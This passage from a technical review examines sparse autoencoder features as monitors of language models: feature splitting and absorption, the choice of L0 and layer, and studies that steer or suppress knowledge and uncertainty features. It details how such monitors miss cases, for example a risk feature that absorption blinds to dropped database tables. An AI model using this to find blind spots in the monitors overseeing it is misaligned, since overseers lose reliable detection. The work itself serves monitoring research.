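Larger dictionaries also tend to divide a general feature into more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a 16K SAE at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B with one feature that was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a classifier on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on, and looked for a jump in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Adding the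 second feature raised F1 a lot for the letter L but hardly at all for N.

Splitting like this does little harm if the monitor keeps both features, but a monitor that uses only one might detect only half of the cases. Splitting was also more common in sparser SAEs, so dictionary size is not the only cause.

Extra features do not always represent new concepts. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that the sparsity penalty leads large SAEs to use features for common combinations of concepts, and they say it is unclear whether this is good or bad for later uses. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited features and an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every hidden state perfectly and still explain nothing, because it could have one feature for each hidden state.

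Larger dictionaries also have drawbacks, mostly while the researcher is choosing features. The encoder of a 16K SAE for Gemma-2-9B takes about 0.12 GB in 16-bit numbers, and the encoder of a 1M SAE takes about 7.5 GB. A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain a feature that scores well by chance. In the earlier example with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the best of a million pure-noise features would have an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.66 for the best of 16,384.

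Finally, some states may be too common for one feature to represent. McDougall and colleagues penalized features that are active very often, and the aggressive form of the penalty eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. If a model were unsure on 20% of its tokens, no single feature in an SAE trained this way could be active on all of them. The signal would have to be spread over several features or left in the reconstruction error.

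### What happens when L0 is too low or too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a right value, or at least a right range, and that an SAE with L0 well below it learns the wrong features. Researchers often treat L0 instead as a free choice in the tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity.

For example, suppose the concepts "medicines" and "overdose risk" have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Half of the tokens contain both concepts, giving a hidden state of (1, 1), and the other half contain only one. The true L0 is 1.5, but suppose the SAE may use only one feature per token. If its two features match the concepts exactly, it reconstructs the single-concept tokens perfectly and has a squared error of 1 on the others, for an average of 0.5.

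If each feature tilts about 32 degrees towards the other, to (0.85, 0.53) and (0.53, 0.85), the error on single-concept tokens rises from 0 to 0.28, but the error on two-concept tokens falls from 1 to 0.11. The average drops to 0.19, so training favours the tilted features. If the encoder follows the same directions, the "overdose risk" feature has a pre-activation of 0.53 on harmless text about medicines, which would raise a false alarm at a threshold of 0.5.

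Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of L0 on artificial data with known features. Their larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the correct features had 4.88. On a plot of reconstruction against sparsity, the wrong SAE would therefore look better than the correct one. They also proved that when L0 is too low, training moves the SAE away from the correct features even if it starts with them.

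Features for concepts that rarely occur together are affected too, since each picks up a negative component of the other. A risk feature could then fall below its threshold when both concepts appear in a text. An L0 that is too high also mixes concepts, but it seems to do less damage. In the same test, an SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct features, whereas at an L0 of 5 every feature was affected.

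Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs that SAE features mix concepts. They expected features that mix the same concepts to have more similar directions, and measured the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder columns. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features and a range of L0 values on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. The similarity rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers using a few SAE features, tested on more than 100 tasks, also did best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for large models.

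That is decent evidence against very sparse SAEs, but weaker evidence for an L0 of 200 in particular. On Gemma-2-2B the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure for ruling out bad values, not for finding the best one. The activation rule also matters. At layer 12 of the same model, JumpReLU SAEs performed much better at a high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest activations across a batch of tokens. This may be because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each feature.

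The first-letter experiments point to lower L0 values. Chanin and colleagues took the single Gemma Scope SAE feature that best matched each letter and measured how well it identified tokens starting with that letter. F1 was highest with an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50–100 in layers 13 to 25. Features from SAEs with higher L0 tended to catch more of these tokens but raise more false alarms.

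The two results may differ because one test used a single feature and the other used several. A monitor that relies on one named feature may therefore need a different L0 from one that combines 20. The tests also used different SAEs and concepts, and Chanin and colleagues warn that the best L0 varied by letter. For either kind of monitor, the Gemma 3 SAEs with a target L0 of 10 look like a poor default.

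### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is a more troublesome failure than splitting. A general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

The main example is a feature at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that seems to mean "starts with S". It has an F1 of 0.81 and is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a second feature that responds to variants of that word is active instead. The second feature's direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first's, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the first does on other S tokens, so it adds roughly the same amount of that direction. Suppressing the second feature greatly reduced the model's ability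 to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, suppressing it no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty can make an SAE's feature for a general concept miss inputs that also contain a more specific one. When the specific concept implies the general one, the SAE can activate one feature instead of two by folding the general direction into the specific feature. In an artificial test, a general concept was present on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always with the general one. The SAE learned a general feature that was inactive whenever the specific concept was present, so it missed a fifth of its cases. When the two concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered both exactly.

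The same thing could happen to a risk feature. Suppose an AI agent's hidden state has one direction for "destructive command" and another for "drops a database table". Deleting a file gives the state (1, 0). Dropping a table is also destructive, so it gives (1, 1).

| Command | Hidden state | Separate features (general, specific) | After absorption (general, specific) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
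| Drop a database table | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

After absorption, the specific feature's decoder column is (0.71, 0.71), and 1.41 times that column is (1, 1). The dictionaries before and after absorption therefore both reconstruct the two states exactly, but the one after absorption uses one feature for the dropped table instead of two. With a penalty of 0.5 per active feature, this reduces the loss on that command from 1 to 0.5.

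A monitor that uses only the general feature now misses every command that drops a table, probably the worst of these commands. Suppose a test contains 800 commands that delete files, 200 that drop tables and many harmless ones, and the feature is zero on every harmless command. If the monitor catches all the file deletions, recall is 80% and AUROC is 0.90, which looks respectable. If only 2% of the destructive commands in the test drop tables, AUROC is 0.99 and barely reflects the missed commands. A researcher who browsed the feature's strongest examples would not notice the problem either, because all of them would be destructive commands.

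The hidden state still contains the information, since its first coordinate is 1 for both commands, so a dense probe could read it. Keeping the specific feature would also solve the problem, but a rule that uses labels can choose that feature only if the labelled data includes enough examples of dropped tables, which is doubtful for rare harms.

Absorption was more common in larger and sparser SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues concluded that adjusting size or sparsity would not remove it. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature did not activate at all and one other feature clearly took its place. They studied a spelling task, which is convenient to study, and their experiments do not show how often absorption affects features for risk or uncertainty.

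One proposed remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which divides its dictionary into nested groups of features, each containing the one before. The training loss includes the reconstruction error of each group on its own, from a small first group up to the whole dictionary. The first group has little room for specific concepts such as dropped tables, so its general features have to cover those cases themselves.

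Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight, particularly with an L0 between 40 and 200. Absorption was one of the five. Their advantage grew with dictionary size, although they were slightly worse at reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for the Gemma 3 suite, which is a reason to expect less absorption in it than in the Gemma 2 suite, but anyone relying on a particular risk feature should still check it for absorption.

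### Choosing a layer

Much published work uses a layer in the middle of the model or somewhat later. Most of Gemma Scope's largest dictionaries are near the middle, and Zeng and colleagues describe reading at about three quarters of the depth as standard practice. This seems reasonable because early layers mostly process the words themselves, while the last layers are so close to the output that a monitor there adds little information beyond answer entropy.

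Evidence on which layer to use is limited. In *The Confidence Manifold*, dense probes worked best at the last layer of GPT-2, while Patel and colleagues' three-feature monitor uses layer 18 of 32. These are different methods on different models, so the two results do not establish a general rule.

Zeng and colleagues ran the fullest sweep of one model, training a separate top-K SAE at each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. Replacing the hidden state with its reconstruction increased the next-token loss by 0.070 at layer 3, 0.104 at layer 7, 0.175 at layer 14 and 0.389 at layer 15. The number of interpretable features varied much less, from a low of 2,675 at the last layer to a high of 3,135. These results are a reason to be wary of SAEs at the very end of a model. They don't show where signs of error are easiest to detect, because Zeng and colleagues evaluated reconstruction and features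 but didn't test any monitors.

The best layer also depends on which token the monitor reads. In the spelling task on Gemma-2-2B, suppressing features on the word itself affected the answer only up to about layer 17. By then, attention heads had copied the first-letter information to the final token. At layer 20, a monitor reading the word would therefore get quite different information from one reading the final token. A sweep over layers should use the same tokens and pooling rule as the finished monitor.

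### The case against one fixed layer

Zeng and colleagues argue that no single layer suits every token, because the information most important to a prediction may be at layer 4 for one token and at layer 11 for the next. Their method, ScopeSAE, chooses a layer for each token and trains one SAE on the chosen hidden states.

ScopeSAE scores each layer by taking the dot product of its hidden state and the gradient of the next token's log-probability with respect to that state. The score is a rough estimate of how much the log-probability would fall if the hidden state were set to zero. For example, if layer 3 has the hidden state (2, 1) and the gradient (0.1, 0.3), its score is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If layer 11 has the hidden state (4, −1) and the gradient (0.2, 0.1), its score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so ScopeSAE uses layer 11.

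Before choosing a layer, the method subtracts the token's average score across layers from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues say this stops differences in gradient size between layers from biasing the choice. As they define it, however, the step shifts and scales all of a token's scores by the same amounts, so it cannot change which layer is chosen.

They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B with layers 3 to 11 as candidates, 16,384 features and 64 active features per token:

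| Measure | ScopeSAE | Top-K SAE at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in next-token loss after reconstruction | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Interpretable features | 5,319 | 2,916 |
| Interpretability score from GPT-4o (1 to 5) | 4.44 | 4.15 |

The negative loss means that, surprisingly, the model predicted the next token better from ScopeSAE's reconstruction than from its own hidden state. Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the model's own top guess in place of the correct next token, to check whether choosing the layer requires knowing that token. The loss still fell, by 0.21. It also fell on three other models, including Llama-3.1-8B. ScopeSAE spread its choices over all nine candidate layers, whereas RouteSAE, an earlier method that learns to choose a layer, used layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens.

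The explanation for the choice of layer is less well supported. When Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of setting each hidden state to zero, instead of estimating it, layer 3 was selected for every token and the improvement in loss disappeared. They attribute this to the damage that deleting an early state does to everything after it. That may be right, but it means that the score works for some reason other than accurately estimating the effect of setting a state to zero.

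The fall in loss came entirely from tokens on which the model's top guess was already correct, where the loss fell by 0.44, but the loss rose by 0.14 on tokens where the top guess was wrong. Zeng and colleagues found that the reconstruction drops parts of the hidden state that have little effect on the next-token prediction. Those parts could include signs that a monitor should detect, such as signs of doubt or of a harmful plan that has yet to affect the wording.

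An inactive feature is also harder to interpret when the method picks a layer for each token. Of 100 features examined, 87 drew all of their strongest activations from a single layer. If a risk feature activates most strongly at layer 3 and the method picks layer 11 for a token, the feature may stay inactive even though the concept is present at layer 3. Choosing the layer also takes an extra backward pass through the model, which roughly doubles the compute needed to run it.

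ScopeSAE's features steered the model more consistently than those of the other SAEs tested. Amplifying features associated with helpful responses produced a response that GPT-4o preferred to the original 62.5% of the time, compared with 26% for the top-K SAE. Doubling the strength of the intervention cut ScopeSAE's figure to 17.5%, as many outputs became incoherent. Zeng and colleagues evaluated reconstruction, feature quality and steering, but not how well the features detect errors or risks. Their results are a good reason to test several layers, but not yet to replace a fixed-layer monitor.

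### Settings behind the published results

The next table lists the settings used to get the results described so far. The first four rows are monitoring or detection studies, and the last four are studies of SAEs themselves.

| Study | Model | Layer | Dictionary size, L0 or features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 3 retained features |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | GPT-2 | 6 | 24,576 features, each tested alone |
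| Mallagundla and Patel | Gemma 3 1B | Ten layers | 16,384 features per layer, 1,500 retained in total |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Llama-3-8B | 24 | 64 strongest features per token; SAE trained with 192 |
| Chanin and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 0 to 25 | 16K and 65K; all L0 versions in Gemma Scope |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B | 5 and 7 | 32,768; L0 swept |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M | 12 and 8 | 4K, 16K and 65K; L0 from 20 to 1,000 |
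| Zeng and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 3 to 11, chosen per token | 16,384; L0 from 48 to 72 |

The studies of SAEs varied L0, some over a wide range, but most monitoring results come from one SAE per layer, so they cannot show whether a different L0 would have worked better. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal varied the number of features kept per token, but only after training, which leaves the feature directions unchanged. A weak result from one setting is therefore only limited evidence against SAE monitors in general, and a strong result may not carry over to another SAE.

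### A defensible way to choose

Training a dense probe at every layer is a sensible first step, because it needs no SAE and one run of the model provides all the hidden states. The probes show roughly where the signal is. The best layer for a dense probe may not be the best for SAE features, so two or three strong layers that have SAEs are worth keeping. If the monitor will read a chat model, the SAEs should be for the chat version where possible.

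At each of those layers, the researcher can compare several L0 values at one dictionary size, and several sizes at a similar L0. Changing both together would make it hard to tell which one mattered. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering L0 values from 20 to 200, because many of their measures depend strongly on sparsity. Given the evidence on mixed features, values of 50 to 200 are the most important to test. The researcher needs to select features separately for each SAE.

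The layer, dictionary size and L0 should be chosen on validation data, but the best setting's validation score will be biased upward. The four fully covered layers of a Gemma 3 model have 48 combinations of these settings for the residual stream. If all 48 gave monitors with a true AUROC of 0.75, and each validation score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would appear to score about 0.79. Real errors would be correlated, because all the monitors are scored on the same answers, so the bias would be smaller, but a fair score still requires a separate test set. When several settings score within the margin of error, the smaller dictionary is the better choice, because it takes less compute to search and is less prone to absorption.

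Before running that final test, it helps to examine the validation cases that a dense probe catches and the SAE monitor misses. If they cluster in one category, such as dropped tables, absorption is a likely cause, and adding the feature for that category may fix it. If they are scattered, the signal may be in the reconstruction error, and a different SAE or the dense probe may work better. The published result should include the scores for every setting tried, so that readers can see whether the monitor works across a range of SAEs or only with the one selected.

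## Controlled experiments on what the model knows and how sure it is

A well-chosen SAE is useful as a monitor only if some of its features respond to what the model knows or how sure it is. To find such features, researchers sort prompts into groups that differ in one respect, such as whether the model knows the film a prompt asks about, and look for features that are more active in one group. They can then change a feature's activity while the model runs and see whether the answers change. Four studies that follow this plan all found features whose activity differs between the groups, but the results of their interventions are harder to interpret.

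### How suppression and steering change a hidden state

Suppression subtracts a feature's decoder column, multiplied by the feature's current activation. In the earlier worked example, the hidden state was (1, 2), and feature 3 had an activation of 0.6 and the decoder column (0.6, 0.8). Suppressing it gives

(1, 2) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 1.52)

The rest of the hidden state stays the same, including the reconstruction error. On tokens where the feature is inactive, suppression does nothing.

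Steering adds the feature's decoder column, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activation vector. With a strength of 2, the vector (1, 2) becomes (1, 2) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 3.6). Steering can be applied whether or not the feature is active, and the strength can be far greater than any activation the feature reaches on real text.

Researchers can also edit the model's weights so that no component can write along the feature's direction. The hidden state (1, 2) extends 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), so removing all 2.2 leaves (−0.32, 0.24). This changes the hidden state more than suppression does, because other features and the reconstruction error also contribute to the 2.2.

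### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that respond to whether a model knows about a person or thing. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

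They encoded the hidden state at the last token of each name and scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known entities than on unknown ones. A feature active on 90% of known films and 10% of unknown films scores 0.8, the difference between the two rates. To find features that work for all four entity types, they ranked features by their lowest score across the types. A feature that scores 0.9 on films, cities and songs but 0.1 on players ranks below one that scores 0.5 on all four. They ranked features for unknown entities in the same way, with the subtraction reversed, and excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens.

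The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The top known-entity feature activated on "Michael Jordan", and the top unknown-entity feature activated on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The two features also distinguished "12 Angry Men" from the invented "20 Angry Men".

As a further check, the researchers tried the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and included Llama 3.1 8B, on which they had repeated the search:

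| Model | Known-entity feature active | Unknown-entity feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but a monitor relying on either Gemma model's unknown-entity feature would miss nearly half of these songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data.

The features might instead respond to how predictable a name is, since famous names are easier to predict token by token. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.07 between a feature's activation and the probability the model had given to the token. These low correlations are weaker evidence against this explanation than they seem, because a feature active on only 0.6% of tokens can hardly correlate strongly with a quantity that varies on every token. If the correlation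 covers all tokens and the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.4, the 0.067 found for the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B would mean that tokens with the feature active were on average about 0.35 more probable than the rest. The model's unknown-entity feature had a correlation of zero, which is better evidence that it detects more than surprising tokens.

### Steering a chat model towards refusal or invention

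Gemma's chat models sometimes decline to answer because they lack the information. Ferrando and colleagues asked these models 100 questions about unknown entities while steering them with features the researchers had found in the base models. They steered at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that end the user's message, and used ten random features as a control.

Steering Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity feature led it to refuse almost every question, for all four types of entity. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but sometimes led the model to invent an answer. When asked when the nonexistent player Wilson Brown was born, the unmodified model declined to answer, but the steered model gave a date in 1994. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and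 in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering with the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals at all.

The SAEs were trained on base models, so chat training seems to have reused a direction that already existed. This is encouraging for monitoring chat models with base-model SAEs, at least for this kind of feature.

However, the researchers steered very strongly, using strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the hidden state. If a feature's direction is at right angles to the hidden state, adding that much of it turns the state by about 63 degrees, so the later layers receive something quite unlike their usual input. In one example, Gemma 2 2B was asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. Without steering, it invented an answer (Berlin). At strengths of 200 and 300 it said it had no access to such details, at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its reply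 began with a stray fragment of a word. Steering can therefore be too strong to produce a clean refusal, even within the range the researchers used.

The researchers also looked for a mechanism in later-layer attention heads that copy facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to the names of known entities. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. The researchers compared each feature with ten random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten, and the unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more than nine. In the 9B model, the top unknown-entity feature beat only one of the ten random features, while the second-ranked feature beat nine, so the feature that best detects a condition is not always the best one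 to steer with.

Steering had much less effect when the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew an entity. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for entities it did not know, and the known-entity feature pushed it only slightly further. A feature can thus strongly affect whether a model refuses but have little effect on what it reports about its own knowledge.

### A feature that predicts wrong answers

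Entity features activate before the model answers and do not indicate whether a particular answer will be right. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched separately, in chat models, for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They removed every question the model refused to answer, split the rest into right and wrong answers, and compared feature activations on one of the tokens just before the answer. They again ranked features by their lowest score across entity types, this time using a t-statistic, the difference between two averages divided by its standard error.

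In the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model, which has 18 layers, the best feature predicted wrong answers on held-out questions with an AUROC of 0.732. The experiment used this model because Gemma Scope has no chat SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The questions covered only films, cities and songs, since the model refused almost every question about players. Features in the Gemma 2 9B chat model also separated right answers from wrong ones.

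On web text, the feature was most active in sentences about things nobody has disclosed, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation or a patient whose condition the police have not released. It may respond to the topic of missing information as well as to the model's own lack of information. The two may well coincide on factual questions, but a monitor using this feature would probably raise false alarms on news reports. The study did not compare the feature with answer entropy or a dense probe, so it is unclear whether an SAE was necessary to get an AUROC of 0.732.

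### A replication in which fewer refusals meant more errors

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the entity experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained for reasoning, and included the missing comparison. These are the AUROCs for telling known entities from unknown ones:

| Monitor | Layer | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single SAE feature | 31 | 0.814 | 0.731 to 0.898 |
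| Dense probe (logistic regression) | 32 | 0.887 | 0.823 to 0.941 |
| Difference between average hidden states | Not stated | 0.859 | Not stated |

The signal was again strongest in the middle of the model, so the detection result seems to carry over to another model family. Vicentino calls the feature and the dense probe statistically indistinguishable, and concludes that the SAE's contribution is interpretability. However, about 50 entities in each group would give an interval as wide as the feature's, and a test of that size could easily miss a real gap of 0.07. The two monitors probably scored the same entities, so testing the difference between them directly would be more informative than comparing their intervals.

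Intervening on the features worked much less well. Steering with the single best feature did not make the model any better at answering questions about entities it knows and declining the others, as a well-calibrated model would. Suppressing 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary, had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than suppressing random sets of 200. By the usual standard for such experiments, Vicentino had found a set of features that controls refusals.

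A Claude model then graded the answers about known entities. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two, and presumably consists mostly of refusals:

| Answers about known entities | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 8% | 0% |
| Wrong | 62% | 77% |
| Neither | 30% | 23% |

A model that refuses fewer questions about known entities looks better calibrated if a researcher measures only refusals. Here the extra answers were wrong, and the model also stopped giving the few right answers it had given before. The random control shows that these 200 features affect the output more than others do, but not that the effect is an improvement.

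Even before any suppression, the model correctly answered only 8% of the questions about "known" entities in the table. Either the questions were hard or "known" meant something weaker than in the original study, which required at least two correct answers per entity. With so few correct answers at baseline, the experiment could hardly have shown improved accuracy from better use of existing knowledge.

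Two other studies had more success with interventions based on what a model knows. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, used sparse projections to find directions associated with invented facts about unknown entities, and report that steering along them changes the model's behaviour with little disruption. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* trains the effect of steering into the model's weights, after which the model answers questions it can answer and abstains from others. Neither result shows that a single SAE feature can control refusals, which is the idea Vicentino tested.

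### Separating unsure from wrong

The entity studies don't establish whether a feature that predicts errors responds to doubt or to the error itself. To separate these, Patel and colleagues used the four groups described earlier (sure and right, sure and wrong, unsure and right, unsure and wrong). They split 14,042 MMLU questions in half, one half for finding features and the other for testing them. On the first half, they recorded every feature at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the final token of each prompt.

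They then made two comparisons for each feature. Comparing unsure right answers with sure right answers keeps correctness the same and changes the model's confidence. Comparing sure wrong answers with sure right answers is meant to do the reverse. A feature passed if it was more active in the unsure or wrong group and the difference was significant at p < 0.05 on a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the values and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The results define three categories, the last of which the study calls "confounded":

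| Category | Passes the unsure comparison | Passes the wrong comparison | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty features | Yes | No | 700 | 7,766 |
| Error features | No | Yes | 255 | 3,778 |
| Mixed features | Yes | Yes | 102 | 934 |

Some uncertainty features have effect sizes above 6 in late layers, while the error and mixed features all have effect sizes below 0.8.

The comparison between wrong and right answers does not hold confidence completely constant, because the wrong answers probably have somewhat higher entropy even within the quarter of questions that count as sure. A feature that responds only to doubt could therefore pass both comparisons and count as mixed. Pairing each wrong answer with a right answer of the same entropy would remove this problem.

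### What happened when they suppressed the features

Patel and colleagues suppressed up to five features per layer in each category, one at a time, and measured accuracy and average answer entropy. Suppressing a single uncertainty feature cut accuracy by as much as 10.21 percentage points in Llama (for a feature in layer 31, the last layer) and 8.70 points in Gemma. Of the 137 error features tested in Llama, 68% had a near-zero effect on accuracy, and the average change was −0.03 points.

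For the mixed features, the researchers kept only those whose suppression lowered entropy without lowering accuracy on the first half of the data. That left 55 features in Llama and 39 in Gemma. They then suppressed all of these together on the second half, and did the same with equally large sets of random active features that had passed the same screening:

| Model | Condition | Accuracy | Average entropy |
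|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No suppression | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random features | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mixed features | 63.01% | 0.205 |
| Gemma-2-9B | No suppression | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Random features | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Mixed features | 67.85% | 0.278 |

Suppressing the features raised accuracy by 1.10 points in Llama and 0.20 points in Gemma, or about 77 and 14 more right answers out of 7,021. Suppression also made some right answers wrong, so whether these gains could be luck depends on how many answers switched in either direction. By a standard paired test, the Llama gain is significant if fewer than about 1,500 answers switched, and the Gemma gain only if fewer than about 50 did. So few switches seem unlikely in Gemma, since the intervention halved its entropy. However, suppressing the same features, which were found on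 MMLU, also raised accuracy on two other benchmarks without any new selection, by 0.81 and 0.70 points in Llama and by 0.23 and 0.63 points in Gemma.

A fall in entropy is desirable only if accuracy rises to match, but the study treats the fall itself as a benefit and concludes that the mixed features harm the model's output. If the model splits the remaining probability evenly, an entropy of 0.824 corresponds to about 75% on the top answer, and 0.205 to about 96%. Llama's confidence therefore rose from roughly 75% to roughly 96%, while its accuracy rose only from 62% to 63%. The confidence figures are rough because average entropy does not convert exactly into average confidence, but they suggest that suppression made the model much more overconfident. Suppression would also make answer entropy a weaker warning sign.

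Patel and colleagues selected mixed features by entropy alone, keeping all 86 whose suppression lowered entropy, without checking accuracy. Suppressing these features lowered Llama's accuracy by 10.78 points. Entropy fell by about as much as before, so the model had become more confident in wrong answers.

### Are the error features false positives?

The error features are the strangest result, since they are supposed to track errors but the model does not seem to use them. Patel and colleagues conclude that the features are real but "functionally inert". A simpler explanation is that many of them may have passed the test by chance, since the study did not correct for the number of tests, which Patel and colleagues acknowledge in the limitations section.

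A feature unrelated to errors has about a 2.5% chance of passing, since the test has a 5% false-positive rate and only half of false positives go in the required direction. Gemma's SAEs have 42 × 16,384 = 688,128 features, so chance could produce about 17,200 passes per comparison. That is more than the 7,766 uncertainty features or the 4,712 features (3,778 error and 934 mixed) that passed the comparison for errors. For Llama, chance could produce about 26,200 passes, but only 357 features passed.

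The true number of chance passes must be lower, because many features are never active on the final token of a multiple-choice prompt, and a feature that is always zero cannot pass. The number depends on how many features are active often enough to pass, which the study does not report. In Gemma, chance could account for all 4,712 passes if about 188,000 features, or 27% of the total, were active enough. If only 5% of features were active enough, chance would account for about 860 passes. In Llama, chance could explain every pass if about 14,300 features were active enough. That is only 1.4% of the features, or about 450 per layer, which is not implausible for 7,000 different questions.

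Other evidence also points to false positives among the error features, or at least to very weak signals. Classifiers trained on these features predicted held-out errors at close to chance. The category was also unstable. When the researchers split questions at the median entropy instead of using only the top and bottom quarters, 7.5% of Llama's error features and 16.4% of Gemma's kept their classification, compared with 90.2% and 63.1% of the mixed features. The new split gave Llama about 89 error features, about 19 of which were among the original 255.

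But most of the original error features moved into the mixed category under the new split, because they now passed the unsure comparison as well. Pure noise would not usually produce this shift. It seems more likely that the original error category contains some false positives and many features that respond weakly to doubt but missed the significance threshold for uncertainty on the smaller set of questions. Patel and colleagues argue that the strict split isolates the cleanest error features, but it also leaves out half the data, and a feature that narrowly misses a threshold may still be related to uncertainty.

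The suppression results cannot show whether the 255 error features are real or noise, because suppressing random features also changed almost nothing. Having no effect seems to be normal for SAE features, and it would be expected of a false positive too. A much better test would be to repeat the comparison on the second half of the questions. If the 255 features were noise, only about six would pass again.

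This doubt does not apply to the other categories. Effect sizes above 6 do not arise by chance in groups of this size, and the mixed features predicted correctness on questions that were not used to find them.

### Withholding answers

Three mixed features from layer 18 of Llama gave the AUROC of 0.787 reported earlier, while answer entropy gave 0.805. The researchers chose layer 18 because it had the highest AUROC, apparently on the same held-out questions. With 7,021 questions, the resulting bias is probably small.

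When the monitor withheld answers at the 0.60 threshold described earlier, the model answered 52.8% of the questions and got 81.29% of those right, compared with 61.91% when it answered everything. Patel and colleagues compared the monitor with a version of the test with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Llama chose that option 8.8% of the time and got 63.67% of the rest right. At a similar coverage of 89.6%, the monitor's accuracy was 65.98%, so most of its apparent advantage comes from withholding far more answers than the model does by itself.

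The study did not test a threshold on answer entropy, although entropy ranks the answers slightly better. If right and wrong answers have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, the features' AUROC of 0.787 gives an accuracy of about 81% at 52.8% coverage, which agrees with the measured figure. Entropy's AUROC of 0.805 would give about 82%. The rise from 62% to 81% therefore shows that withholding doubtful answers works on MMLU and that three features from halfway through the model contain most of the information needed to do it, but it does not show any gain over entropy.

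### Feature rivalry

The three studies so far look at features separately. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) examines whether uncertainty appears in the relationship between features. The hypothesis is that an uncertain model activates several competing concepts that suppress one another, which would make some pairs of features negatively correlated.

The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and PopQA, a set of short factual questions. For each question, the study sampled 20 answers and measured the entropy of their first words on a scale from 0 to 1. It then compared 200 ambiguous questions (entropy above 0.7) with 200 unambiguous ones (entropy below 0.5). At each of 13 layers, it calculated the correlation between every pair of 300 features across the questions in each group. The rivalry score is the 5th percentile of these correlations,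 and a more negative score means stronger rivalry.

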